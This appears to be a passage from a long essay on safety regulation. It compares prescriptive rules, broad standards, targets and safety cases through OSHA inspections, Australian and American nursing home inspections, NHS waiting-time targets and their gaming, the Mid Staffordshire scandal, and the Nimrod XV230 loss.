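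The evidence for this comes mostly from interviews with inspectors and their superiors at federal, state and city agencies, and with managers at about 20 firms, including foundries, refineries, trucking companies and dairies. The researchers did not choose the firms systematically, so the interviews show how resentment can arise but not how often it reduces safety work. In some of the same interviews, managers described using detailed rules to argue for safety measures with their own colleagues. Several corporate safety managers said that supervisors cooperated more readily when told that a change was required by law. A transport director used the federal truck rules to push for proper maintenance and limits on drivers' hours. McCaffrey (1984), in *Decentralizing Occupational Health and Safety Regulation*, likewise notes a common view that companies' safety staff had become far stronger since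 OSHA's creation.

Giving inspectors discretion has its own risks, which John Scholz modelled as a repeated game. If the inspector punishes every violation, the firm hires lawyers and the hazard remains while they argue. If the inspector accepts a promise to fix it, the firm may stall. Coglianese and Kagan summarise Scholz's solution as "tit for tat": the inspector overlooks minor breaches while the firm deals quickly with serious ones, and imposes prompt, costly penalties when it delays or lies. Inspectors must therefore be able to tell serious hazards from minor ones, and honest managers from those who only sound honest. Overworked or gullible inspectors who try to cooperate may become dangerously lax.

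### How many injuries inspections prevent

Critics of OSHA also argued that its rules dealt with the wrong hazards. Levin cites a study that found the standards of the 1970s could affect only about 25% of job-related injuries, even with ideal enforcement, and that OSHA had reduced such injuries by no more than 5%. McCaffrey reports a related criticism, that most accidents involve brief violations of safe practice. An inspector who comes once in several years is unlikely to see a ladder that a worker props on a wet floor for ten minutes.

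If both of Levin's figures are right, OSHA was achieving at most about a fifth of what its standards could have. Weak enforcement could explain much of that gap. OSHA began with 400 inspectors, and the law capped the fine for a violation likely to cause death or serious harm at $1,000. According to a study McCaffrey cites, inspectors reached 15% of manufacturing firms with 11 to 49 employees in 1977, and 29% of those with 100 or more. The 25% ceiling is a stronger point against the rules themselves, because preventing the other three-quarters of job-related injuries depends on training, supervision and the judgment of people on site.

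Early studies had trouble measuring the effect of inspections because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where people have been getting hurt, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad year anyway. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) by studying workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's workplace safety agency had chosen for inspection at random. They matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the others. They found no sign of lost jobs, lower sales or more business failures.

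Ling Li and Perry Singleton found a narrower effect in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019). OSHA had been targeting workplaces whose injury rates exceeded a cutoff, so Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. Inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work, but only in the following year, and other injury rates did not change. Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random, and reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

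These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that inspection by the book does more harm than good. If resentment and minimal compliance usually outweighed the benefit of getting hazards fixed, injuries would have risen after a visit. But the experiments do not show that the rules were well written, because inspected and uninspected firms were under the same rules and neither group was tested under broader ones. Alongside prescriptive rules, California's inspectors also enforce a management-based rule that requires every employer to have a written injury prevention programme.

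### When employers ask for more detail

OSHA has since moved towards broader standards, and some employers' lawyers dislike those as well. In *Breach of Faith*, Breger and Sapper (2024) complain that many of OSHA's "performance standards", the American term for outcome standards, are too subjective for an employer to know what the law requires. Breger had been the Labor Department's chief lawyer, and Sapper had practised at a law firm that represents employers.

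They object to outcome standards that rely on words such as "adequate" and "reasonable", not to outcome standards in general. A 90-decibel limit on the noise reaching a worker's ears, for example, leaves the employer free to choose the method, and anyone with a meter can check the result. When OSHA issues a vaguely worded standard, they say, it promises flexibility but often forgets the promise once enforcement begins. An employer may not learn what "adequate" means until an inspector decides that its measures fall short.

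An old OSHA rule required fire extinguishers weighing up to 40 pounds to hang with their tops no more than five feet above the floor, and heavier ones no more than three and a half feet. Critics called it a "Mickey Mouse" standard, but an employer could use a tape measure to be sure of complying. Breger and Sapper conclude that specific rules may suit some situations better than broad ones, despite decades of scholarship favouring broad rules.

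In July 2025 OSHA proposed to repeal its minimum light levels for construction sites, including five foot-candles for general work areas. Employers would still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but they would have to judge for themselves how much light is enough. That month the agency also extended a 70% reduction in fines from firms with up to 10 employees to firms with up to 25, and offered a 15% reduction to employers who fix a hazard immediately. Only the second reduction resembles tit for tat, because small firms get the first regardless of how they behave.

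### Benzene at the Yorktown refinery

An environmental case shows more clearly how a specific rule can misdirect money. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency and the oil company Amoco agreed to measure what Amoco's refinery at Yorktown, Virginia, was releasing into the air, water and ground. Federal rules on benzene, which causes leukaemia, required Amoco to control vapour from the refinery's wastewater, and the company spent more than $30 million to comply. The measurements showed that much more benzene was escaping at the dock, where workers pumped gasoline into barges. The wastewater rule did not cover the dock, and controls there would have been far cheaper. The joint study, published in 1992, estimated that the refinery could achieve nearly all the required reductions for about a quarter of the cost if it could choose its own methods.

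Critics of regulation often cite Yorktown, and the detailed form of the rule was at fault, because it covered one source of benzene regardless of what the others emitted. But Amoco's compliance was not box-ticking, since the equipment it installed kept benzene out of the air. The rule also had not stopped Amoco from looking at its own dock.

A looser rule, such as a cap on the refinery's total benzene emissions, would have directed the money better only if someone had measured the emissions first. The study that measured them took more than two years and cost over $2 million. A small plant could not afford that, and a company that measures its own emissions under a cap has a reason to find low numbers. In 1995 the agency addressed the problem nationwide with another specific rule, covering vapours from loading tankers and barges.

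### Nursing homes with 31 standards and with over 500

Inspectors can measure wastewater and docks with instruments, but in nursing homes they have to judge matters such as whether staff treat residents with respect. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that precise rules made it harder for inspectors to agree on these judgments.

In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, negotiated by governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. One called for a "homelike environment" and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. By 1986, American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards to check, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most of them. The Braithwaites had been rather embarrassed by the Australian standards, and used to assure American regulators that Australia would soon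 develop proper guidelines.

The Braithwaites then tested whether Australian inspectors agreed with each other. At 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, an experienced nurse inspected the home at the same time as the official team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing ratings. On the standard for a homelike environment, they agreed in 88% of homes. The correlation between the nurse's total scores for the homes and the team's was 0.93, where the maximum is 1.

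American researchers had sent two teams into the same homes and compared the deficiencies, or breaches of particular rules, that each team cited.

| American study | Homes | Time between visits | Citations that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of all deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of the first team's citations |

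Conditions can change in a month, which may explain some of the Wisconsin result. Such changes cannot explain most of it, because nursing homes tend to fix problems after a first inspection, and the second team found many more problems than the first.

However, the Australian and American percentages are not directly comparable, because the Australian figures count agreement that a home passed a rule and the American ones don't. If two teams each cite 20 breaches from a rulebook of 500 rules, with five in common, only a quarter of each team's citations match. Yet the teams agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%, because both passed the home on 465 of them. The Braithwaites partly answer this objection by noting that fewer than half the homes passed on 12 of the 31 Australian standards, and that the two sides agreed on failures as often as on passes. The Australian inspectors were probably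 more consistent, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

American nursing-home professionals agreed fairly well about the quality of a home when they had a short list of criteria to work from. In a pilot study in Wisconsin, two-person teams rated homes on just 11 criteria, with a reliability of 0.78. In a larger sample, scores on this list had almost no relation to the number of citations that government inspectors had issued.

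### The reliability paradox

The Braithwaites explain this by what they call the reliability paradox, in which making each rule more precise can make inspections as a whole less consistent. They watched 44 inspections in the United States and 59 in Australia. No team can keep a thousand rules in mind. One American inspector said that colleagues cited about 10% of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Teams agreed on what was wrong with a home, looked for rules to cite, and ticked "met" for every other rule, often without reading it. At one home, the food problems looked too serious for the team to check in the time it had, so it marked every dietary standard as met and sent for a dietician, who failed the home on many of them two weeks later.

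Long rulebooks also gave inspectors more discretion, the opposite of what legislators intended. An inspector could record the same problem as one violation or three, and as minor or serious, depending on which rules they looked up. Australian inspection teams had few enough standards to discuss each one, list the evidence for and against, and explain every rating to the home's managers.

Required methods of checking caused a different problem. Where inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff wheeled in people who were asleep. One manager told the Braithwaites that a home could "achieve paper compliance without real compliance". In a New York study, the protocol required inspectors to assess pressure sore treatment from patients' charts. One inspector watched the care itself and found that it was poor and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators recorded the inspector's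 decision to watch the care as a departure from the protocol.

This is good evidence that detailed rules and checking methods can turn inspection into paperwork, but it doesn't show that shorter rulebooks would have worked as well in American homes as in Australian ones. About 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the new standards, and the industry had helped write them. In America, broad standards would have met the same demands for detail again. Nursing homes had pressed for tighter wording because they thought it unfair when one home failed a vague standard and a similar home passed. Consumer groups wanted rules that would stand up in court, and legislators wanted less room for inaction.

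The Braithwaites also point out that inspectors can agree with each other and still be wrong. A twelve-inch ruler that is really thirteen inches long gives the same wrong answer every time. They had some evidence that the inspectors were accurate, since directors of nursing who rated their own homes gave scores close to the inspectors'. But they found signs that inspectors in different Australian states applied the standards differently, and their study did not compare residents' health in the two countries.

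### Ritualism, and what happened later in Australia

In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) later called the wider problem ritualism, a term they took from the sociologist Robert Merton. It means following the accepted methods of reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal. Box-ticking is one form of it, and both inspectors and the firms they inspect can be ritualistic.

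One American home in their book had rats, and its staff had no training in resuscitation. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets in advance. Inspectors had previously made the home put goals into residents' care plans, so it wrote easy ones, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week." The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but a nursing home's lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case, and they took little action. The goal requirement was closer to a management-based rule than a prescriptive one, since the home chose its own goals. A precise rule against signing blank medication sheets would at least have given the inspectors something simple to prove.

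Broad standards did not protect Australian residents either. Braithwaite and colleagues describe two nursing aides who gave a resident an enema with a garden hose and punctured the resident's bowel. From the late 1990s Australia replaced the inspections that the Braithwaites had studied with accreditation, which required homes to achieve 44 broadly worded outcomes. In 2016 assessors found that Oakden, a state-run home in Adelaide for older people with severe mental illness, met all 44. The next year South Australia's chief psychiatrist reported rough handling, overuse of restraints and poor medical care there, and the state closed it. A national royal commission concluded in 2021 that at least one in three people in aged care had experienced substandard care.

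These failures are stronger evidence against broad standards in general than against the inspections of 1987 to 1993, because the process around the standards had since changed. The royal commission also blamed low funding and too few trained staff, which better-worded standards alone would not have fixed. Australia responded partly with highly prescriptive rules. Since July 2023 homes have had to keep a registered nurse on site at all hours, and from October 2024 they had to provide an average of 215 minutes of care per resident per day, 44 of them from a registered nurse. A home can meet these requirements and still treat its residents badly, but it can no longer claim that a badly understaffed night shift is adequate.

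## Targets in the English health service and the Mid Staffordshire hospital

Usefully, inspectors can count Australia's minimum care minutes. England had already used numerical targets to run much of its National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the Department of Health gave hospital organisations, known as trusts, a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and by 2003 the ratings covered every kind of NHS trust. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that each rating summed up about 50 kinds of target, but a small set of "key targets" counted most. For hospitals, these were mainly about waiting times.

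Newspapers printed the results. Trusts with three stars earned some freedom from central oversight. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the health secretary called the 12 hospitals that got no stars in the first year the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

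A target is a numerical outcome standard. If an ambulance service has to reach 75% of its most urgent calls within eight minutes, its managers still decide how many ambulances to buy and where to park them. The English experience is therefore evidence about what happens when a government measures a result and punishes people for missing it. It is weaker evidence about prescriptive rules, although a prescriptive rule can create similar pressure if inspectors check only the records.

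### How managers game a target

Bevan and Hood took their list of likely problems with targets from the Soviet Union, where planners set production targets for state enterprises for some 60 years. One was the ratchet effect, which arose because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A factory director who beat the plan by 25% could expect a much harder plan the following year, so sensible directors beat it by only 5%.

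Threshold effects arise when every trust faces the same target. Trusts below the target have a reason to improve, but those that already do better can let their performance slip to the target without losing anything. Basing each trust's target on its own past performance would reduce this problem but strengthen the ratchet effect, so it is hard to fix both at once.

Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of unmeasured work. The multitask model predicts this when tasks compete for the same effort. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that one hospital had met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

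How much gaming occurs depends partly on who runs the service, and Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of provider. "Saints" report their own failures, as St George's in London did in 2000 when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. "Honest triers" don't volunteer bad news, but they don't manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but game the target when they have reason and opportunity. For example, a voter complained to Tony Blair in 2005 that a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours had led to a refusal to book appointments further ahead. "Rational maniacs" reject the government's aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

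Targets work best when most providers belong to the first two types. Bevan and Hood worry that under a harsh regime, honest managers will see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming the targets too.

If a government knows only that a trust has met its target, it cannot tell which of four situations applies. The ambulance examples in the table are invented.

| What is really happening | Ambulance example |
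| --- | --- |
| Performance is good everywhere, including where nobody measures it | Crews reach urgent calls faster and no other patient waits longer |
| The measured work is good and the unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad | Crews reach urgent calls faster because they leave other patients waiting for hours |
| The trust meets the target in a way that defeats its purpose | A car arrives in seven minutes without the equipment to treat the patient |
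| The trust has missed the target and hidden the fact | A controller changes 8 minutes 40 seconds to 7 minutes 59 |

Telling these apart requires auditing the figures and examining work that has no target, which nobody in England did systematically. The trusts supplied much of the data on which the government rated them, and evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole", and note that ministers who wanted to announce shorter waits had little reason to fix it.

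### Eight minutes to an emergency

All four countries of the United Kingdom set their ambulance services the same target, which was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening (category A calls) within eight minutes. Only England tied the target to star ratings. Its ambulance trusts were supposed to meet the target by March 2001, but only 3 of 32 did so in 2000–01. Star ratings for ambulance trusts began in 2002, and by 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met the target.

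Wales gave its ambulance service until the end of 2001 to meet the target and had no star ratings. When the service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, and the service missed those targets too. Scotland and Northern Ireland set later deadlines and also reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. Lack of money probably doesn't explain the Welsh results, because the service spent more per head than rural services in England and was still slower.

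Hospital waiting lists followed a similar pattern. According to official figures, at the end of March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of the reported improvement in England was false, however. If staff record response times honestly, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. At some trusts it rose to a spike just inside eight minutes and then dropped. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, used the number of responses in the minute before the limit to predict the number in the minute after it, and compared the prediction with the records. It concluded that staff at about a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. One trust had a spike at every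 whole minute because staff rounded times by hand, not because they were gaming the target.

The inspectorate estimated that corrections added at most 6 percentage points to any trust's performance, while trusts had improved by up to 20 points since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the star ratings produced a substantial real improvement. That is probably right, but the estimate covers only altered times. Trusts also differed fivefold in the share of emergency calls they put in category A, and they did not all start the clock at the same moment. Either choice could improve a trust's score without producing a spike. Staff at many trusts alleged that controllers reclassified calls to suit the target, though the inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once.

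The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistleblowers came forward, an official audit found that 6 of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. At the Wiltshire trust, control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

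Less urgent calls had a separate target, 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 in rural ones, that counted for less in the ratings. The number of trusts that met it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04, and then to 7 in the six months after the government dropped the target. This looks like output distortion, although the figures alone can't show that crews were late to these patients because they were hurrying to others.

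Officials had justified the eight-minute target with an estimate that it could prevent as many as 1,800 heart attack deaths a year among people under 75. Faster recorded times do not prove that the target saved those lives. Some ambulance staff complained that a crew officially failed if it saved a patient but took 8 minutes and 1 second to arrive. Bevan and Hamblin wanted the government to also count how often crews restarted a patient's heart. Auditors could then examine trusts whose recorded times improved without an improvement in that measure.

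### Stafford Hospital

Critics of NHS targets most often cite Stafford Hospital, which the Mid Staffordshire trust ran in the English Midlands. Between 2005 and 2009 its staff left patients in soiled bedclothes, put drinking water out of their reach and failed to help people who could not feed themselves. In the emergency department, untrained staff decided which patients needed care first. Robert Francis, a barrister, led an inquiry into the hospital and reported in 2010. He then chaired the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), which examined why the many bodies overseeing the hospital had not intervened.

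Targets played a part. The trust had fallen from three stars to none in 2004. Emergency nurses were under heavy pressure to meet a four-hour limit on patients' stays, and the nursing regulator later struck off two senior nurses over falsified discharge times. Francis's first inquiry listed "target-driven priorities" among the hospital's problems, alongside bullying, low morale and denial.

Financial pressure mattered at least as much as the targets. In 2006–07 the trust set out to save £10 million and cut more than 150 posts, although its wards were already short of nurses. Its board was also applying for foundation trust status, which gave hospitals more independence if they could show sound finances and management. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, approved the application in February 2008. Within weeks another regulator, the Healthcare Commission, opened the investigation that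 exposed how bad the care was. In the inquiry's *Press Statement*, Francis blamed a system that had "put corporate self interest and cost control ahead of patients".

The Healthcare Commission did have standards for what the targets left out. After the last star ratings in 2005, each board declared every year whether its trust met broad core standards on matters such as safety and dignity. The Commission compared these declarations with data it already held and visited only a minority of trusts. Bevan and Hood had warned that moving from site visits to self-assessment would make gaming harder to discover. Self-assessment also meant that a board could pass in good faith if it did not know what its wards were like.

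The worst neglect at Stafford therefore happened under broad standards against which the board assessed itself, while managers concentrated on a precise target and a budget. Critics can fairly say that the target drew attention away from basic care. But Stafford is a poor argument for replacing precise requirements with broad ones, because it had both, and the broad ones did not ensure that patients could reach their water. Nobody knows how the hospital would have treated its patients with the same cuts and no targets.

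Many witnesses blamed the hospital's culture. Francis thought this was "arguably too easy an excuse", because the inquiry had often found more specific explanations, and because blaming culture could let organisations and their leaders escape responsibility.

### How many patients died at Stafford

The best-known figure from the scandal, the number of deaths, is one of the least reliable. When the public inquiry reported, Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) gave it as up to 1,200, and newspapers often wrote of 400 to 1,200. These estimates compare the number of patients who died with the number a statistical model predicts from their ages, diagnoses and other recorded illnesses.

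The prediction depends on the accuracy of the hospital's records. In an invented example, the model predicts 1,000 deaths and 1,100 patients die, an excess of 100. If the hospital's clerks had left out many patients' other illnesses, complete records might raise the prediction to 1,080 and cut the excess to 20. Researchers at the University of Birmingham argued in 2009 that differences in recording could bias the ratios, while the Imperial College London team that had developed them defended the method. Even a genuine excess doesn't identify patients who would have lived with better care. Francis concluded in 2010 that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths.

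The uncertainty gave people a reason not to act. Bruce Keogh, a heart surgeon and the medical director of the NHS, told the public inquiry that doctors who receive bad results first say the data are wrong, then that the analysis is wrong, and only then try to sort out the problem. He thought it would have been sensible to send someone in to look while the academics argued.

Francis did not want to abolish targets. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported his view that they are not always bad, but that patient safety must remain the priority and managers should threaten people's careers only over misconduct or serious incompetence. His 290 recommendations also called for more requirements, including a set of fundamental standards with "no tolerance of non compliance" and practical procedures for meeting them. He listed following standard procedures as one sign of a good safety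 culture. Since 2015 the law has required care providers to keep people safe, treat them with dignity and give them enough to eat and drink, among other things. These duties are broad, but inspectors can recognise some breaches, such as leaving a thirsty patient without water in reach, without long guidance.

### The four-hour target and deaths

The four-hour limit that caused so much trouble at Stafford probably saved lives in England as a whole. From 2004 it required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 the government lowered the threshold to 95%. Hospitals gamed it from the start. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them in time, which left those ambulances unavailable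 for new calls. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the target affected patients. They could not compare patients treated with and without it, because it applied everywhere and there were no systematic records from before it began. Instead, they used bunching, a method that infers the effect of a limit from how cases cluster near it. Their data covered visits to English emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013, when more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit.

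In the 2018 working paper, Gruber and colleagues assumed that the target made no difference to patients who left within three hours or after about six hours and 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to those two groups to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the target. They then compared that curve with the actual pattern to work out how much time the target saved. The estimate in the published version is 21 minutes for each affected patient.

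Estimating the effect on deaths required another step, because patients who stay longer are usually sicker. If the target makes some of them leave just before four hours, the death rate among patients leaving then should rise even if nobody's treatment has changed. To use invented numbers, suppose 600 patients would have left in the last hour before the limit anyway, and 2% of them die within 30 days. The target adds 400 patients who would otherwise have left later, of whom 4% would have died. The combined death rate should be 2.8%. If it is only 2.4%, the target has apparently reduced deaths by about 14%, which is the reduction Gruber and colleagues found. In the working paper, this was the effect after 30 days, and it shrank to about 3% after a year.

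The calculation depends on doctors not having picked healthier patients to move forward. If they did, those who stayed past four hours would be unusually sick, the expected death rate would be too high, and the calculation would overstate how many lives the target saved. The patients who moved forward were similar to the others in age and in how many had come by ambulance, and slightly more of them were women. These similarities are reassuring, but doctors know a lot about their patients that the records leave out, so the result is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

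Falsified times are a less likely explanation. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and faced fines they could have avoided by altering a few more records. Admissions and costs also jumped at four hours, which would not have happened if staff had only changed the times.

Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the deadline. They ordered more tests and admitted about 12% more of the affected patients, apparently often just to meet the target, since the extra admissions involved little further treatment. Costs rose by about 5%. But deaths fell most among patients with the most serious diagnoses, whose waits had also fallen most, and the reduction in deaths was no larger when hospitals had more room to admit people. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers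 worked, reports the largest benefits for conditions such as sepsis and stroke, and none for several cancers, for which an hour's delay matters much less. It estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

A target can be gamed and still do more good than harm, because a hospital under pressure to meet a deadline responds in several ways at once. Altering a record helps no patient. An unnecessary admission wastes money, though it may free a doctor to see someone else. Diagnosing sepsis 20 minutes sooner can save a life, and enough of those diagnoses can outweigh a lot of waste. A net benefit is more likely when the target measures something close to what harms people. Long waits are dangerous for the sickest emergency patients, so even a manager who cared only about the target helped them somewhat by shortening their waits. At the eye hospital, by contrast, patients'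 sight depended on follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover.

A national average can also improve while one hospital fails its patients badly, so the 14% reduction does not contradict what Francis found at Stafford. The figure is an incomplete measure of the policy's effects because it leaves out the staff and computer systems that hospitals added to meet the target.

### Targets since the star ratings

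The four-hour target stayed in place after the star ratings ended, but hospitals gradually stopped meeting it. They last met it for 95% of patients nationally in July 2015, and by December 2019 the figure was 79.8%. The health secretary suggested scrapping the target, and NHS England tested alternatives that included an average waiting time. IFS researchers cautioned that a faster target for named conditions such as sepsis might miss patients whose illness nobody had yet recognised, and that these patients benefit from a deadline that covers everyone.

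In the end the government kept the four-hour target but set lower interim goals: 76% for March 2024, 78% for March 2025 and March 2026, and 82% for March 2027. It also brought back public rankings in September 2025, when it published league tables of NHS trusts, with more freedom for the best performers and possible pay cuts for senior managers at persistently poor ones. The 14% estimate is a weak guide to what this version will achieve, because it comes from years when most hospitals met or nearly met the target.

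Ambulance targets have changed more. In 2017 England replaced the eight-minute limit with an average of seven minutes for the most urgent calls, which removes most of the reward for changing a recorded time of 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 59. Wales went further in July 2025, and now judges its ambulance service's response to cardiac arrests mainly by how many patients reach hospital with their heart beating again. This is close to the measure that Bevan and Hamblin called for in 2009.

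## The RAF Nimrod safety case and the loss of aircraft XV230

An organisation that writes a safety case chooses its own argument that a system is safe enough, rather than having to meet a numerical target. Critics of prescriptive rules often recommend safety cases for this reason, and some AI developers have begun writing them for their models. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had a safety case for its Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan.

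On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand province when its crew received two warnings, one of a fire in the bomb bay. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating the wider causes and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

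Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a compartment containing an air duct running at about 400 degrees. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969, and its successor connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct in about 1979 and installed the permanent refuelling system in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, points out that quite possibly nothing on XV230 broke. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. An inspector who checked each part against its specification could therefore have passed the aircraft. To find the danger, someone had to think about how the parts would affect each other, which is what a safety case is for.

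### How the safety case was written and signed off

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, to identify, assess and reduce hazards that could destroy them. Work on the Nimrod safety case had begun in 2001 and ended in 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, listing the hazards and then working out how to control each one. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet carried out the third, dealing with the hazards that remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

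According to *The Nimrod Review*'s executive summary, BAE Systems rushed the work and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation to investigate them further. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

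The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work with little supervision. It signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable".

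The document was also wrong about the aircraft, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual explains.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
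| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

A Nimrod pilot and a mechanic could have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had taken part in the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway" and that they were writing down what they already knew. Haddon-Cave found that the task became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

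Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He knew where the fire had started, which makes any hazard look more obvious, but the information needed to identify this one had been available at the time. Maintenance records showed the fuel leaks, and a hot-air duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

### Engineers, managers and the 20% target

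Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes the Ministry of Defence during this work. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry merged the support branches of the army, navy and air force. The new organisation's first chief set it a goal of cutting costs by 20% by 2005–06. By mid-2002 it had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives, and it then adopted a recommendation from the consultants McKinsey to cut staff by 20–40%. Meanwhile, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept them flying longer than planned.

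Engineers lost authority during these years. In the 1990s the Chief Engineer of the RAF was responsible overall for the airworthiness of every fleet, and personally questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft. One former official recalled that anyone who did not know exactly what was happening to their fleet would be "skinned alive". This questioning stopped when the ministry abolished the post in 2000. Strict protocols in the 1990s also ensured that the chain of engineering managers never had two non-engineers in a row. But between 2002 and 2005, the leader of the Nimrod team reported in turn to a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could realistically have challenged his decisions on airworthiness.

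Haddon-Cave called this a "triumph of generalists over specialists" in his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), and said there was too much reverence for the young MBA. The second chief of the support organisation, a career helicopter pilot, told the review that he had not felt fully qualified for the job, and had taken a two-week course at a business school. The organisation's business plan for 2003 listed 12 top risks, and none concerned safety or airworthiness.

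This is much stronger evidence that engineers lost authority than the interviews with construction firms, but it gives little support to the claim that safety rules were responsible. The ministry removed engineering posts to save money and simplify its structure, not to make room for compliance staff. The Nimrod team was also distracted mostly by financial work. Its leader was preoccupied with savings and reorganisation, and the head of its technical section with negotiating support contracts. In the multitask model, the task competing with hazard analysis was cost cutting, which no safety regulator had asked for.

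Some of the people who failed were also engineers. The team's leader was a qualified aeronautical engineer who had chosen to act as his own project engineer, and one of the three BAE managers Haddon-Cave criticised most was the company's chief airworthiness engineer. The stronger system of the 1990s had not removed the danger either, even though the duct and the refuelling system were in place throughout that decade. Haddon-Cave considered the organisational failures a significant cause of the accident, but restoring the Chief Engineer might not have saved XV230.

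Auditors noticed little of this. In February 2004, a preliminary audit described the team's safety management system as "comprehensive and robust". Another audit, in September 2005, praised its accurate training records and its management of the hazard database. Both audits focused on process, like many of those that Hutchinson and colleagues studied.

A rule requiring the ministry to assess how any reorganisation could affect safety might have helped. Civil nuclear sites had to do this from April 2000, but the armed forces had no equivalent requirement until 2006. The chief who set the 20% goal did not carry out an assessment first. Haddon-Cave rightly thought that responsible leadership required one whether or not a regulation did, but the leaders had not carried one out when it was left to their judgment.

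### A flexible rule that produced paperwork

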